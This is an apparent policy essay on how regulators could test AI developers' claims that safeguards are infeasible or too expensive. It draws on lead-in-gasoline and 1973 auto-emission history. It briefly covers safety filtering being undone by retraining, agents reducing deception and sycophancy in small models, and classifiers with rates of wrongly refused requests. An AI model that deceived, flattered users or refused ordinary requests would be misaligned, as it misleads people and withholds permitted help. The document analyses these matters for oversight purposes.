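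The four documents agree, but they draw on many of the same experiments, so they are not independent tests. A better reason to believe the claim is that the researchers who ran those experiments wanted the methods to succeed, whereas the evidence for most infeasibility claims comes from a firm that would prefer the measure to fail. EleutherAI publishes open models and had objected to parts of SB 1047, so it would have welcomed a safeguard that lasted. The UK AI Security Institute worked on *Deep Ignorance*, the most hopeful study of filtering, and then on the study by Maiwald and colleagues, which found that filtering did not last. The researchers described their methods in public, tried to break them and reported that they could.

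The claim could still become false. Maiwald and colleagues found that undoing a filter became harder as models grew, and they think the difficulty might become an obstacle for much larger ones. Other researchers are looking for something stronger than filtering. *DETER* (November 2026) explores whether developers can use the text they would otherwise discard to make a model harder to retrain on the subject of that text.

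Developers have also claimed that a safety measure works when that suited them. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), some have cited filtering to justify publishing their weights. A regulator should test that claim as carefully as a claim of infeasibility. A developer cannot consistently tell one official that filtering makes a model safe to publish and another that no safeguard on a published model can last.

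Even a true claim that a measure is infeasible may excuse a developer from less than it appears to. Filtering makes misuse harder without preventing it, so a regulator could still require it as one of several precautions. A developer can also keep its weights private, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. The lack of a lasting safeguard is a problem only for a developer that intends to publish its weights, and it is also a reason not to publish them.

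### Why findings expire

A regulator that accepts an infeasibility claim is accepting that a competent search found no way to carry out the measure. What counts as a competent search depends on how much effort searching takes, and in some fields AI has made that effort very small.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to fix ten faults in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed methods and shared their results. They could train the model for about 30 minutes at a time on a single chip, and they worked for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving. The agents reduced all ten faults, and the improvements held on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to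 4.7 times as large. The models' general ability stayed mostly intact.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Not counting the chips, five agents working for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $128, less than one hour of a researcher's time.

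This comparison favors the agents. The human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 attempts and was partly due to luck. But a regulator needs to know whether a developer could have searched harder at a reasonable price, not whether agents are better than people, and for these ten faults the answer changed. A developer that assigned two engineers to one of these faults in 2024 and found nothing might have made a respectable effort. If it had submitted the same record in late 2026, the regulator could have asked why it had not spent a few hundred dollars on agents.

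The results extend beyond small models. In a separate experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data raised that version's safety score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The score covered only the ten faults.

Some infeasibility claims will go out of date faster than others. The agents succeeded because they could measure each fault quickly and cheaply, try a fix and measure again. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that their results may not extend to problems where success is hard to judge, or to faults that nobody has yet learned to measure. A developer's claim that it cannot make its model less sycophantic may need reviewing within months. A claim that it cannot meet the SL5 security standard may last longer, because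 nobody can quickly and repeatedly test defences against attacks by a leading intelligence agency.

A finding that a measure works can also become outdated. Filtering information out of a model's training data may be enough while the model can use only what it learned in training, but inadequate once its developer lets it search the web. A regulator should therefore record each finding's date, the models and tools it was based on, and the changes that would require reconsidering it. For a filter, those changes would include a much larger model, a new ability to search, and a published method that did better on the same test.

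## Testing a claim that a measure costs too much

When a developer says that a safeguard is too expensive, the regulator has to find out what it would cost, who would pay, and what benefits it would bring. Leaded gasoline is a useful first example because the industry and the government both used computer models to estimate the cost of removing lead.

### What it would cost to remove the lead

In December 1965 Ethyl Corporation, which sold the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead (TEL), presented a forecast at a Public Health Service symposium in Washington. Its *Evaluation of Use vs. Non-Use of TEL in Gasoline* (1965) compared the lowest-cost ways for American refiners to make the country's gasoline with and without lead. Ethyl predicted that making it without lead would require about $3 billion of new equipment, roughly a third of what refiners had already invested in processing plant. Gasoline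 would cost 30 percent more to make, and at least 100 small refineries would probably have to close.

Ethyl had an obvious interest in a high figure, but it set out its assumptions, so readers can check them. It assumed a yearly charge for new equipment of 36 percent of the purchase price: 4 percent for maintenance, 2 percent for insurance and property taxes, and 30 percent for depreciation, interest, income taxes and profit. On $3 billion of equipment, that comes to about $1.1 billion a year, and a charge of 18 percent would halve it. Income tax is a real expense for a refiner, but for the country as a whole it is a transfer rather than a cost. Ethyl also assumed that refiners would have to replace all the lead while keeping octane at its existing level. However, it left out the extra labour that more complicated refineries would need, which lowered the estimate.

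Nobody ever tested this forecast. Regulators removed the lead in steps, while new cars built for unleaded fuel replaced the old ones.

By 1985 much of the country's gasoline was already unleaded, and the EPA wanted to cut the lead in the rest by about 90 percent. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) estimated the cost in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, using a model of the refining industry built for the Department of Energy. The model calculated the cheapest way to meet fuel demand under a given lead limit. The EPA's economists ran it once with the old limit and once with the new one, and took the difference as the cost of the rule. If the model overstated refiners' efficiency, it did so in both runs, so most of the error cancelled out.

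They also ran it with less favourable assumptions to see when refiners would fail to meet demand. That happened only under very unlikely combinations of bad conditions, and only in summer, when people drive most.

These were their estimates for the first full year of the new limit and for 1992, in millions of 1983 dollars:

| | 1986 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Children's health | 600 | 358 |
| Adult blood pressure | 5,897 | 4,691 |
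| Other pollutants | 222 | 248 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 914 | 749 |
| Fuel economy | 187 | 164 |
| **Total benefits** | **7,821** | **6,211** |
| Refining cost | 608 | 441 |
| **Net benefits** | **7,213** | **5,770** |
| **Net benefits without blood pressure** | **1,316** | **1,079** |

Schwartz and his colleagues expected the rule to keep 172,000 children below 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1986. They calculated the figure for children by multiplying that number by $3,500, made up of $900 for medical care and $2,600 for extra schooling. They gave no value to preventing lasting damage that treatment and schooling could not repair, or to lowering lead levels in children already under 25 micrograms.

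The blood-pressure figure was much larger and much less certain. It depended on two new studies linking lead to blood pressure in men, and most of it came from about 5,000 deaths avoided each year, valued at $1 million apiece. The EPA's guidelines allowed values from $400,000 to $7 million per life, which would have put the total for those deaths between about $2 billion and $36 billion. The EPA did not rely on the studies in setting the limit because other scientists had not had time to review them. It published its results with and without the blood-pressure benefits, so readers could see that the rule's benefits exceeded its costs either way.

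By the table's estimates, the rule would have paid for itself even without any health benefits. Lead and the chemicals added with it corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs, so the rule was expected to save drivers about $1.1 billion on maintenance and fuel in 1986, nearly twice the refining cost.

Many drivers hadn't switched to unleaded gasoline, even if it would have saved them money, because they had old cars and believed the engines needed lead, and because the savings were harder to notice than the price at the pump. According to EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985), regular leaded fuel was seven cents a gallon cheaper than unleaded, but people who put it in cars designed for unleaded lost about 19 cents a gallon through poorer performance and repairs.

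Nobody knows what the rule cost. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) reports that no one re-estimated the cost afterward. World oil prices collapsed soon after the rule took effect, which hid any effect the rule had on gasoline prices. Some evidence suggests the forecast was about right or somewhat high. Refiners gave up leaded gasoline faster than the EPA expected, and the price gap between the two fuels narrowed as the EPA had predicted. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) also found that refiners installed one octane-raising process when the EPA had expected them to still be planning it. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* lists the forecast as accurate in its summary of cases, but the evidence doesn't support that because none of it measures the rule's cost.

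### Costs that anyone can count early, and benefits that come late

The 1985 study is the favourite example of people who say that cost-benefit analysis can favour strict rules. Clark and Miller (1987), in *EPA's Use of Benefit-Cost Analysis*, credited it with a tighter standard and $6.7 billion in additional net benefits. It was unusual in putting a monetary value on net benefits, which only six of the 15 analyses of major rules that the EPA prepared between 1981 and 1986 did. For many of the other nine, the scientific or economic data did not exist.

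In *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions*, Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey (2005) argue that the same test would have blocked the first limits on lead in the 1970s. The EPA adopted those limits because it judged lead dangerous, without first showing that the benefits exceeded the costs. As refiners used less lead, a national health survey in the late 1970s recorded a decline in the amount in people's blood. Schwartz and his colleagues needed that survey to estimate how many children a further cut would protect. Ackerman and his co-authors say that if the EPA had waited for such an estimate before acting, it might still have been waiting in 2005.

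They are right about the health benefits. But measuring drivers' savings did not require blood tests, and some of the evidence was available early. In the mid and late 1960s, Ethyl itself ran 64 matched pairs of cars, with one car in each pair on leaded fuel and the other on unleaded. The leaded cars needed 16 valve jobs and the unleaded ones six, although the unleaded cars needed more replacement cylinder heads. An economist in 1973 could have counted such savings. They might not have outweighed the cost of the first limits, since refiners then had more lead to replace.

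Ackerman and colleagues also chose their cases to support an argument, and they object to cost-benefit analysis on principle. Still, the difference in timing is real and applies to AI. A developer can estimate its computing bill before a safeguard is in place, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that the safeguard prevented. A regulator that requires advance proof that benefits exceed costs puts the burden of persuasion on whoever wants the safeguard, and makes it heaviest for the harms with the least data.

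### Whether forecasts are usually too high

The best-known evidence that industry exaggerates the costs of regulation is weaker than people who favour regulation often suggest when they say industry should expect no sympathy. This is partly because most of the evidence concerns forecasts by government agencies rather than by industry.

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), the published version of the 1999 study, compared agencies' forecasts for 28 rules with later estimates of what the rules had cost. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of three. But the main American agencies showed no similar tendency to overestimate the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution.

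The working paper, which covered 25 of the rules and counted a forecast as accurate if it came within 25 percent, gives the breakdown for unit costs:

| Who made the forecast | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OSHA | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| State and foreign agencies | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Total cost is the unit cost multiplied by the quantity, so a forecast can be wrong about either, and the totals alone don't show which. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in all, and the final bill is $10 million. Perhaps every factory found a way to comply for $100,000, which is good news. Or perhaps half the factories ignored the rule, and the public got only half the protection.

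OSHA's limit on lead in workplace air was partly a case of the second kind. Employers spent less than OSHA had forecast, largely because they relied on hygiene and protective gear instead of new equipment, and a slump in the price of lead had closed some plants. According to Harrington and colleagues, the wet smelting process that OSHA had counted on was still "on the horizon" in the mid-1990s. As of 1994, lead levels still exceeded the limit, so the low spending did not prove that the industry had exaggerated the cost of meeting it.

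The evidence on industry forecasts is thinner. Harrington and his co-authors left those forecasts out because firms may have strategic reasons to inflate them. They mention a 1980 study by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, which compared forecasts of capital spending on pollution control with what firms later reported. The EPA's forecasts ranged from 26 percent too low to 156 percent too high, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. The data were highly aggregated, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

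A study by the consultants Baker & O'Brien for the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, predicted that a limit on sulfur in diesel would close refineries, reduce supply and make the United States a net importer. Schink and Singer (2012) compared this forecast with the outcome in *Economic Analysis of the Implications of Implementing EPA's Tier 3 Rules*. In 2010 the country produced a million barrels a day more than the consultants had projected and had net exports of 458,000. The predicted shortage did not happen, but these figures do not measure the cost of compliance, since demand abroad could also have raised production.

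The same consultants later estimated that a stricter limit for gasoline would add six to nine cents to the cost of a gallon, but that was the cost for the refinery least able to comply. Schink and Singer divided the consultants' own total of $2.39 billion a year by about 124.5 billion gallons and got an average of 1.9 cents. They thought even this was about twice the true figure, because the consultants had assumed much higher equipment prices than installers quoted. Their study also had an interested sponsor, an association for emissions control technology, but anyone can repeat the division. Regulators should always ask whether a cost estimate is for the average firm or the one least able to comply.

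Later work has made the pattern less clear. In 2014 the EPA published a retrospective study of five of its own rules. Capital spending under the rule for pulp and paper mills was 55 percent lower than the agency had forecast, while the unit cost of the locomotive rule was probably higher than forecast for some types of engine. Fraas and colleagues, two of whom work at the EPA, then reviewed 28 published studies of 13 EPA rules. They could judge the forecast of total cost for only three rules, and found two probably too high and one about right. The EPA's unit cost forecasts were probably too high in four cases and too low in two. The reviewers declined to generalize about whether EPA forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

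Surprisingly, the forecast they found to be about right was for the trading scheme for sulfur dioxide from power stations, which is often the first example in arguments about inflated costs. Some early industry estimates had reached $1,500 a ton, and by the late 1990s a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Yet in the first two years power companies spent roughly $700 million to $900 million a year, within the EPA's forecast of $700 million to $1.5 billion. Costs per ton later fell below the forecast.

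### Why forecasts go wrong

Innovation is the usual explanation for why measures cost less than forecast, and it is often right. Equipment for cleaning power-station exhaust removed about 95 percent of the sulfur dioxide, while forecasters had assumed 80 to 85 percent. A new process for removing vinyl chloride from plastic resin came on the market within a year of OSHA's rule, and direct costs were only a fifth to a quarter of the forecast. Other adjustments were much simpler. When American officials set a limit for a pesticide residue in beef, they had heard that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but only three cows died because the farmers changed how they managed their herds.

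Delay complicates this explanation because, as Harrington and colleagues point out, an industry may protest, win a postponement and use the time to find a cheaper method. Its first estimate then looks too high, though it might have been accurate had the rule taken effect at once. Chemical companies, for example, searched intensively for substitutes in the two years before the American rule on ozone-destroying gases. A regulator comparing a developer's forecast with the eventual cost should therefore check that both refer to the same deadline.

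Some overestimates arise without dishonesty. A firm that doesn't yet know what the final rule will require has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way to meet it, so it quotes the price of equipment already on the market. Agencies get much of their data from these firms, and may also prefer a high estimate because it is easier to defend in court. A company will complain about an estimate far below its real costs, but nobody has the same incentive to report one that is far too high.

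Strategic exaggeration is harder to prove, because a deliberately inflated estimate can look the same as a cautious one. People who oppose a rule have reason to overstate its cost. The incentive is reversed for people who want a project approved. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and bridges, reportedly gave legislators low estimates to win approval and raised them once construction had started.

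Cost forecasts can also be too low. The EPA expected refiners to have plenty of cheap ethanol made from grasses and farm waste by now, but the technology has not reached commercial scale. The agency also underestimated the cost of Arizona's vehicle inspection programme and of replacing the pesticide aldicarb, whose substitutes worked less well than it had assumed. A promising AI safeguard may likewise fail to become cheap, even though other technologies did.

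The samples are also unrepresentative. Researchers study rules for which they can find data, and power stations report a great deal of it. Eight of the 25 rules in the working paper used market incentives such as tradable permits, a much larger share than among rules in general, and agencies had overestimated costs for seven of those eight. Firms under such a rule can choose the cheapest way to comply, or pay another firm to do it. A developer ordered to install a particular safeguard on a particular model has no such choice, so the record of tradable permits is weak evidence of what the safeguard would cost.

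The regulator should make the developer state the quantity and the unit cost separately, and give the date and method for each figure. It should not cut every developer's estimate in half, because many forecasts turn out to be about right, and developers who expected the cut would double their figures.

### The dispute over the cost of the EU AI Act

The first big argument about the cost of AI regulation was mostly about quantity. In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the European Commission's proposal would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. It also estimated that a small company with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000.

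The think tank had taken its unit costs from research for the Commission led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. That research estimated that compliance could add about 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. In September 2021 the CEPS researchers replied in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* that the figure applied only to high-risk systems, and in full only to companies that were doing none of what the law would require. Much of the €400,000 was the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch, and many companies already had one.

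These objections can greatly reduce a cost estimate. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to count as high-risk. If high-risk systems accounted for 10 percent of AI spending, an estimate of €31 billion for all AI would fall to €3.1 billion. If the companies concerned were already doing half of the required work, it would fall again to about €1.6 billion. Both reductions assume less new work at the same unit cost.

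CEPS had the better argument about how to use its estimate, but that estimate was also a forecast, and its researchers were defending their own work. Neither side estimated the cost of the law that Europe eventually adopted, which added duties for general-purpose models that were not in the 2021 proposal. Because the high-risk duties were delayed, nobody can yet compare either estimate with actual spending.

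If a developer already tests its models for dangerous abilities, a law that requires those tests adds only the cost of doing them differently or reporting them. A developer should therefore submit its current safety budget alongside its estimate of the new one. Otherwise it can count work it would have done anyway as a cost of the law.

An upper limit on the cost of audits and reports is easier to estimate than one for a technical safeguard, because most of the cost is people's time. Suppose an outside audit and the work of answering it occupied 50 specialists for a year at $400,000 each. That would cost $20 million, or 0.4 percent of revenue for a developer at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $5 billion. A developer of that size could not plausibly call the audit ruinous unless it expected the cost to be many times higher. The same audit would take all the revenue of a company that brought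 in $20 million, and that company's objection would be sound.

### How the price of one safeguard fell

Computing costs can change much faster than salaries. In early 2025 Anthropic described Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard that uses separate AI models to check users' requests and the main model's answers, and to block help with things such as chemical weapons. The classifiers raised the computing power needed to run the main model by 23.7 percent and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

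In January 2026 Anthropic reported on a new version that added about 1 percent to computing costs and refused 0.05 percent of ordinary requests. The saving came largely from checking in two stages. A test that uses signals from inside the main model, and takes very little computation, screens every exchange. Only the suspicious ones go to a classifier that takes more computation.

A developer that told a regulator in February 2026 that classifiers add 24 percent to compute would have been quoting a real published result, but the figure would have been more than 20 times too high. This is the strongest reason to require a date and a method with every cost estimate. However, the example covers only one safeguard, and Anthropic measured both versions itself, on its own models. A company that rents its model from someone else may not have access to the internal signals that the lower-compute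 test needs, and other developers might need months of work to get the same result.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has revenue of $1 billion a year and spends $400 million a year on the computing power to serve its customers. A regulator proposes to require classifiers, and the developer objects that they would add 24 percent, or $96 million a year, to its serving costs. The dollar figures are invented, but the rates come from Anthropic's two versions of its classifiers.

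At 1 percent, the computing would cost $4 million. But the developer would also need people to build the classifiers, retrain them and look into complaints. Ten engineers at $600,000 each, including overheads, would cost $6 million a year.

The classifiers also refuse some harmless requests. If the developer loses each such request's share of revenue, a refusal rate of 0.38 percent costs $3.8 million and a rate of 0.05 percent costs $500,000.

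| Yearly cost | Older method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $96 million | $4 million |
| Engineering | $6 million | $6 million |
| Wrongly refused requests | $3.8 million | $0.5 million |
| **Total** | **$105.8 million** | **$10.5 million** |
| Share of serving costs | 26% | 2.6% |

The developer's estimate is about ten times too high if it can use the newer method. But a regulator who replaced 24 percent with 1 percent would underestimate the cost, because the full cost is more than two and a half times the computing bill. Engineering is now the largest expense, and it would not be much lower for a smaller firm. A developer with serving costs of $10 million would pay $100,000 for computing and perhaps still $6 million for engineers, unless it could buy the classifiers from a supplier.

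The cost of refusals is the least certain item. A customer may cancel the whole contract if the filter keeps blocking legitimate chemistry work. If each refusal costs ten times its share of revenue, the totals rise to $140 million for the older method and $15 million for the newer one. The developer should have to support a figure like that with records of complaints and cancellations, since nobody else has them.

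Whether $10.5 million is too much depends on how much harm the classifiers would prevent. If the regulator expects them to prevent an average of $60 million of harm a year, they would be worth requiring at the newer method's cost but not at the older one's. The regulator doesn't need to know the exact overhead to decide. Engineering and refusals cost $6.5 million, so the measure is worthwhile as long as the computing costs less than $53.5 million, which is an overhead of about 13 percent.

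A test can settle whether the developer's overhead would be above or below 13 percent, which is now the point in dispute. The developer can process a sample of its own traffic with and without the classifiers, and record the computing time and refusals for each run. An outside auditor should choose the sample and check that the developer used the best method available to it. If that is the older method, the developer has a good economic claim for now, and the regulator should ask what the developer would need to adopt the newer one.

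## Granting or refusing relief when the evidence is incomplete

If a deadline arrives before the tests are finished, the regulator has to decide using the evidence it has. It can enforce the rule in full, excuse the developer altogether, or grant a variance with a time limit and conditions. The EPA had to make such decisions about carmakers in 1973 and about oil refiners over the following decade, and some went badly.

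### The one-year delay of 1973

In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit gave EPA administrator Ruckelshaus 60 days to reconsider the carmakers' request for an extra year to meet the 1975 emission limits. This time his staff sent the companies its forecasting method in advance, met their engineers, and dropped or changed many of the features the companies disputed. The evidence had also improved. Six cars from General Motors' latest test fleet had run the full 50,000 miles, and three still met the limits at the end.

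In his ruling of April 11, which opens the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), Ruckelshaus estimated how much of its range each company could get certified. At 95 percent confidence, the minimum was 93 percent of sales for General Motors, 55 percent for Ford, 26 percent for American Motors and International Harvester, and zero for Chrysler. The industry-wide figure was 66 percent, which he thought too little to meet the basic demand for cars.

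Ruckelshaus was more worried about production. Nobody had mass-produced catalytic converters for cars, and the industry would need more than ten million in the first year. General Motors and Ford predicted serious production problems, but he might have discounted their testimony because they wanted a delay. He gave more weight to Walker Manufacturing, which made containers for the converters, and W. R. Grace, which made catalysts. Both also expected trouble, although a delay would cost them sales. A regulator judging an AI developer's claim should look for witnesses who would likewise lose sales from a delay, such as a company that sells monitoring software and admits the software isn't ready.

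Requiring converters on every car risked stopping the assembly lines. If no car needed one, however, the industry would be just as inexperienced a year later. Ruckelshaus therefore suspended the 1975 limits for a year and set two interim limits, one for California and a looser one for the rest of the country:

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 national limits | 3.0 | 28 |
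| 1975 interim limits, national | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1975 interim limits, California | 0.9 | 9 |
| Suspended 1975 limits | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Most cars could meet the national interim limits without a converter. In California, where about a tenth of the country's new cars were sold, he expected conventional cars to need one. A single national limit in between would have forced the companies with the weakest technology to fit converters to most of their cars, while the leaders fitted few. Under the California plan, every company had to learn to make converters, but on a small enough scale that a failure would do limited damage. An AI regulator could do something similar by having every developer introduce an unproven safeguard on one product first.

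California was also a good place to test the competition, because two Japanese companies that planned to sell cars without converters, Honda and Toyo Kogyo (the maker of Mazdas), sold many of their American cars there. Toyo Kogyo had met the 1975 limits with a rotary engine, although the engine used 15 to 17 percent more fuel. Every Honda that the EPA tested passed easily. These cars showed that the limits could be met without a converter, but American carmakers could not have copied them in time, since Ruckelshaus estimated that retooling for Honda's engine would take considerably more than five years. He could still make sure that the two companies competed against rivals that had to pay for converters.

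The D.C. Circuit had warned that relaxing the limits at the last minute would hurt whichever company had prepared for them. Ruckelshaus announced the delay more than a year before the 1975 models went on sale, so carmakers had some time to adjust their plans. But his staff expected the delay to have no measurable effect on carbon monoxide in seven of the 25 regions that needed extra traffic controls, which implies somewhat dirtier air in the other 18.

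### A penalty too severe to use

Ruckelshaus also had to decide whether each company had acted in good faith, and he had serious doubts about Chrysler. It had spent about a third as much on emission control per dollar of sales as Ford and General Motors. In September 1972 it passed over Engelhard, whose catalysts had the best test record, for a supplier whose catalysts of that type it had never tried in a car. The choice saved about $5 a car. Engelhard suspected that Chrysler was also punishing it for testifying to the EPA that spring. Ruckelshaus read six volumes of subpoenaed documents but could not decide whether that was true.

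He accepted Chrysler's good faith "with serious reservations," mainly because a finding against the company could have shut it down and put large numbers of innocent employees out of work. He had no other sanction available, so Chrysler faced little risk of such a finding.

A regulator that could only order an AI developer to withdraw its main product would have the same problem, especially if hospitals and other businesses relied on that product. Threats of smaller penalties are more credible. The regulator could fine the developer for each day of delay, stop it from signing up new customers, or suspend only the feature that lacks the safeguard.

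### Ten years of relief for small refiners

The EPA's limits on lead in gasoline raised a different problem, because some companies could comply much more cheaply than others. Small refineries often lacked the equipment to make high-octane fuel without lead. The EPA and Congress gave them repeated relief:

| | Large refiners | Small refiners |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 plan | 1.7 grams per gallon in 1975, falling to 0.5 in 1979 | Exempt until 1977 |
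| October 1980 | 0.5 | 0.8 to 2.65, depending on size |
| November 1982 | 1.10 per leaded gallon | 1.90 per leaded gallon, which a court struck down |
| July 1983 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| July 1985 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| January 1986 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Until late 1982, the lead limits applied to the average across all of a refiner's gasoline, so a refiner could put more lead in its leaded fuel as it sold more unleaded. The later limits applied only to leaded gasoline.

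Small refiners' relief from the limits on lead in gasoline was supposed to end in 1977, but it lasted in some form until July 1983, and the EPA once proposed making it permanent. In August 1982, the agency suggested a limit of 2.50 grams for small refiners and 1.10 for everyone else. But it estimated that small refiners, with their lower costs, would take business from large ones, and that their share of the lead in gasoline would rise from 9 percent in 1982 to 34 percent in 1990. A refinery slightly over the size limit could cut its output to qualify, and a large company could sell a small plant. An exemption for small AI developers could create the same incentives. For example, a large developer might release a model through a small affiliate.

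The EPA changed its mind that October and set a limit of 1.10 grams for everyone. Small refiners had until July 1983 to reach it. But they had to meet an interim limit of 1.90 grams from November 1, only two days after the final rule came out, and they sued.

*Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983) upheld the EPA's final limit on lead. The EPA had relied on a model that treated all small refineries as one, and the judges accepted this because refineries without the right equipment could buy high-octane ingredients or rights to use lead from others. The agency did not have to show that every small refinery would survive.

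The court struck down the interim limit. In February and August, the EPA had told small refiners that they could put off buying equipment and promised that the final rule would allow time for construction. The refiners had no warning of a strict limit that would apply almost immediately.

The evidence that small refiners could meet the 1.90-gram standard at reasonable cost was also weak. The EPA called the change slight because small refiners already averaged 2.17 grams, but that average included companies that only blended ingredients from other refineries. The refineries that processed oil averaged 2.36 grams, or 2.50 according to the small refiners, who said that three of the plants in the EPA's data were too big to count as small. Going from 2.50 to 1.90 is a cut of 24 percent, about twice the 12 percent implied by the EPA's average. The EPA also assumed that refiners could buy lead rights,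 but a market for them could not have appeared in two days.

The court gave the EPA a week to write a replacement, and the agency went back to the old, looser scale until July. The EPA would have done better to propose a modest interim limit and collect evidence for it. The conditions in an AI variance also need supporting evidence, since a developer may be no more able to meet a temporary requirement than the original one.

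### Letting late firms pay early ones

In late 1982, the EPA began allowing refiners to trade lead rights. Suppose the limit is 1.10 grams of lead per gallon and a refiner makes 100,000 gallons of leaded gasoline with 0.90 grams in each. It has used 20,000 grams less than its allowance and can sell the difference. A second refiner makes 50,000 gallons with 1.50 grams in each, which puts it 20,000 grams over, so it buys those rights, and the two refiners together still average 1.10 grams per gallon.

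This partly solves the problem the D.C. Circuit saw in Ford's position, because the company that is behind gets more time but has to pay the company that is ahead. Loeb's *Leading the Charge* describes how trading also changed the politics. When the Reagan White House reviewed the lead limits in 1981, everyone expected it to relax them. But refiners that had already invested in making unleaded fuel did not want competitors to escape the expense, and trading let the administration help small refiners without giving up the limits.

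*The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) reports that traded rights grew from about 7 percent of refiners' lead use in 1983 to more than half in 1987. Small refiners were mostly buyers. The programme probably saved the industry hundreds of millions of dollars, although the estimate relies on anecdotal prices because the EPA did not collect price data. *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption* (Kerr and Newell) studied refineries from 1971 to 1995 and found that under trading, new equipment went more often to the refineries that could use it cheaply.

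In 1985 the EPA also let refiners that cut lead early save their unused lead rights and use them until the end of 1987, even after the limit had fallen to 0.10 grams. The agency gave no credit for cuts that California's stricter law already required, and a court upheld this in *Union Oil Co. of Cal. v. EPA* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1987). An AI developer should likewise get no credit towards a variance for safeguards that another law already requires.

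Trading would be hard to copy for AI. A gram of lead does similar harm whichever refinery added it, but one developer's excellent security does nothing to protect another's model weights from theft. A regulator could still charge a developer that gets more time roughly what it saves by not complying, so that the delay gives it no advantage over rivals that are ready to comply.

### What the EPA failed to check

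The system for saving lead rights depended on refiners' own reports of how much lead they used and how much gasoline they made. *Vehicle Emissions* (GAO, 1986), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the EPA had no requirement to verify either number. About 400 companies filed reports in December 1984 and about 900 six months later. Many of the new filers were service stations that mixed alcohol into leaded gasoline, which made them refiners under the EPA's rules and gave them rights to sell. One employee checked the reports by hand, and two part-time employees handled the data.

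GAO found errors in 35 percent of the 374 reports it sampled. Two refiners had apparently sold rights they did not have. By June 1986 the EPA had identified 25 potential violations but had acted on none, because it had not yet written an enforcement policy. The Department of Energy had production figures that could have exposed false reports, but its confidentiality rules kept it from sharing them.

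The worst case dated from before refiners could save rights. Employees at one company had overstated its production for a year, which let it use about 300 million grams more lead than it was allowed. The company discovered and reported this, and the EPA proposed a fine of about $2.6 million. Lead rights then usually cost less than a cent a gram, so buying enough to cover the excess would have cost up to $3 million. Prosecutors also charged the employees, which no doubt worried other refiners more than the fine did. But a firm that thinks it will probably escape detection has little reason to fear a fine about equal to what it saves. If it has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be more than four times the saving to deter it.

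### Terms for an AI variance

A narrow variance covers only a named measure, model and use, so a developer that has real difficulty with one product must still comply for the rest. But it gives the developer a reason to move work into the exempt category, and the regulator will have to spend time deciding what belongs there, as the EPA did when it tried to define a small refinery.

Every variance should also have an expiry date. Without one, relief tends to continue because nobody wants to end it. The regulator may pick the wrong date, which could force engineers to rush or require another hearing a year later. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that a regulator can be stricter about the main rule when limited relief of this kind gives firms a "safety valve". That works only if the developer has to make its case again, with new evidence, to get more time.

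Substitute safeguards protect people in the meantime. The national interim limits set in 1973 allowed half the emissions that the 1974 rules did, even though the full limits were delayed. But substitutes take money and engineers away from the permanent solution, and a developer that has spent heavily on them may want to keep them instead.

Publishing the reasons for a decision makes favouritism harder to hide and shows later applicants what they have to prove. Ruckelshaus published his doubts about Chrysler and a detailed account of its dealings with suppliers. The main objection is that publication could reveal trade secrets, but redaction can prevent most of this. The public version should state the performance the developer reached, how far it fell short and what it has to do next, but leave out security details, suppliers' prices and how the safeguard works. The developer should have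 to explain what harm each disclosure would do, because otherwise it may mark everything secret. The law should also let agencies share confidential files with one another, which would have helped the EPA.

Independent testers stop the developer from choosing only tests that suit its claim, but giving them access creates a security risk, and a good test takes weeks. The regulator should appoint the testers and bill the developer, so that the testers don't depend on the developer for their next contract. The regulator also needs a rule against retaliation, because a supplier in Engelhard's position might otherwise keep quiet.

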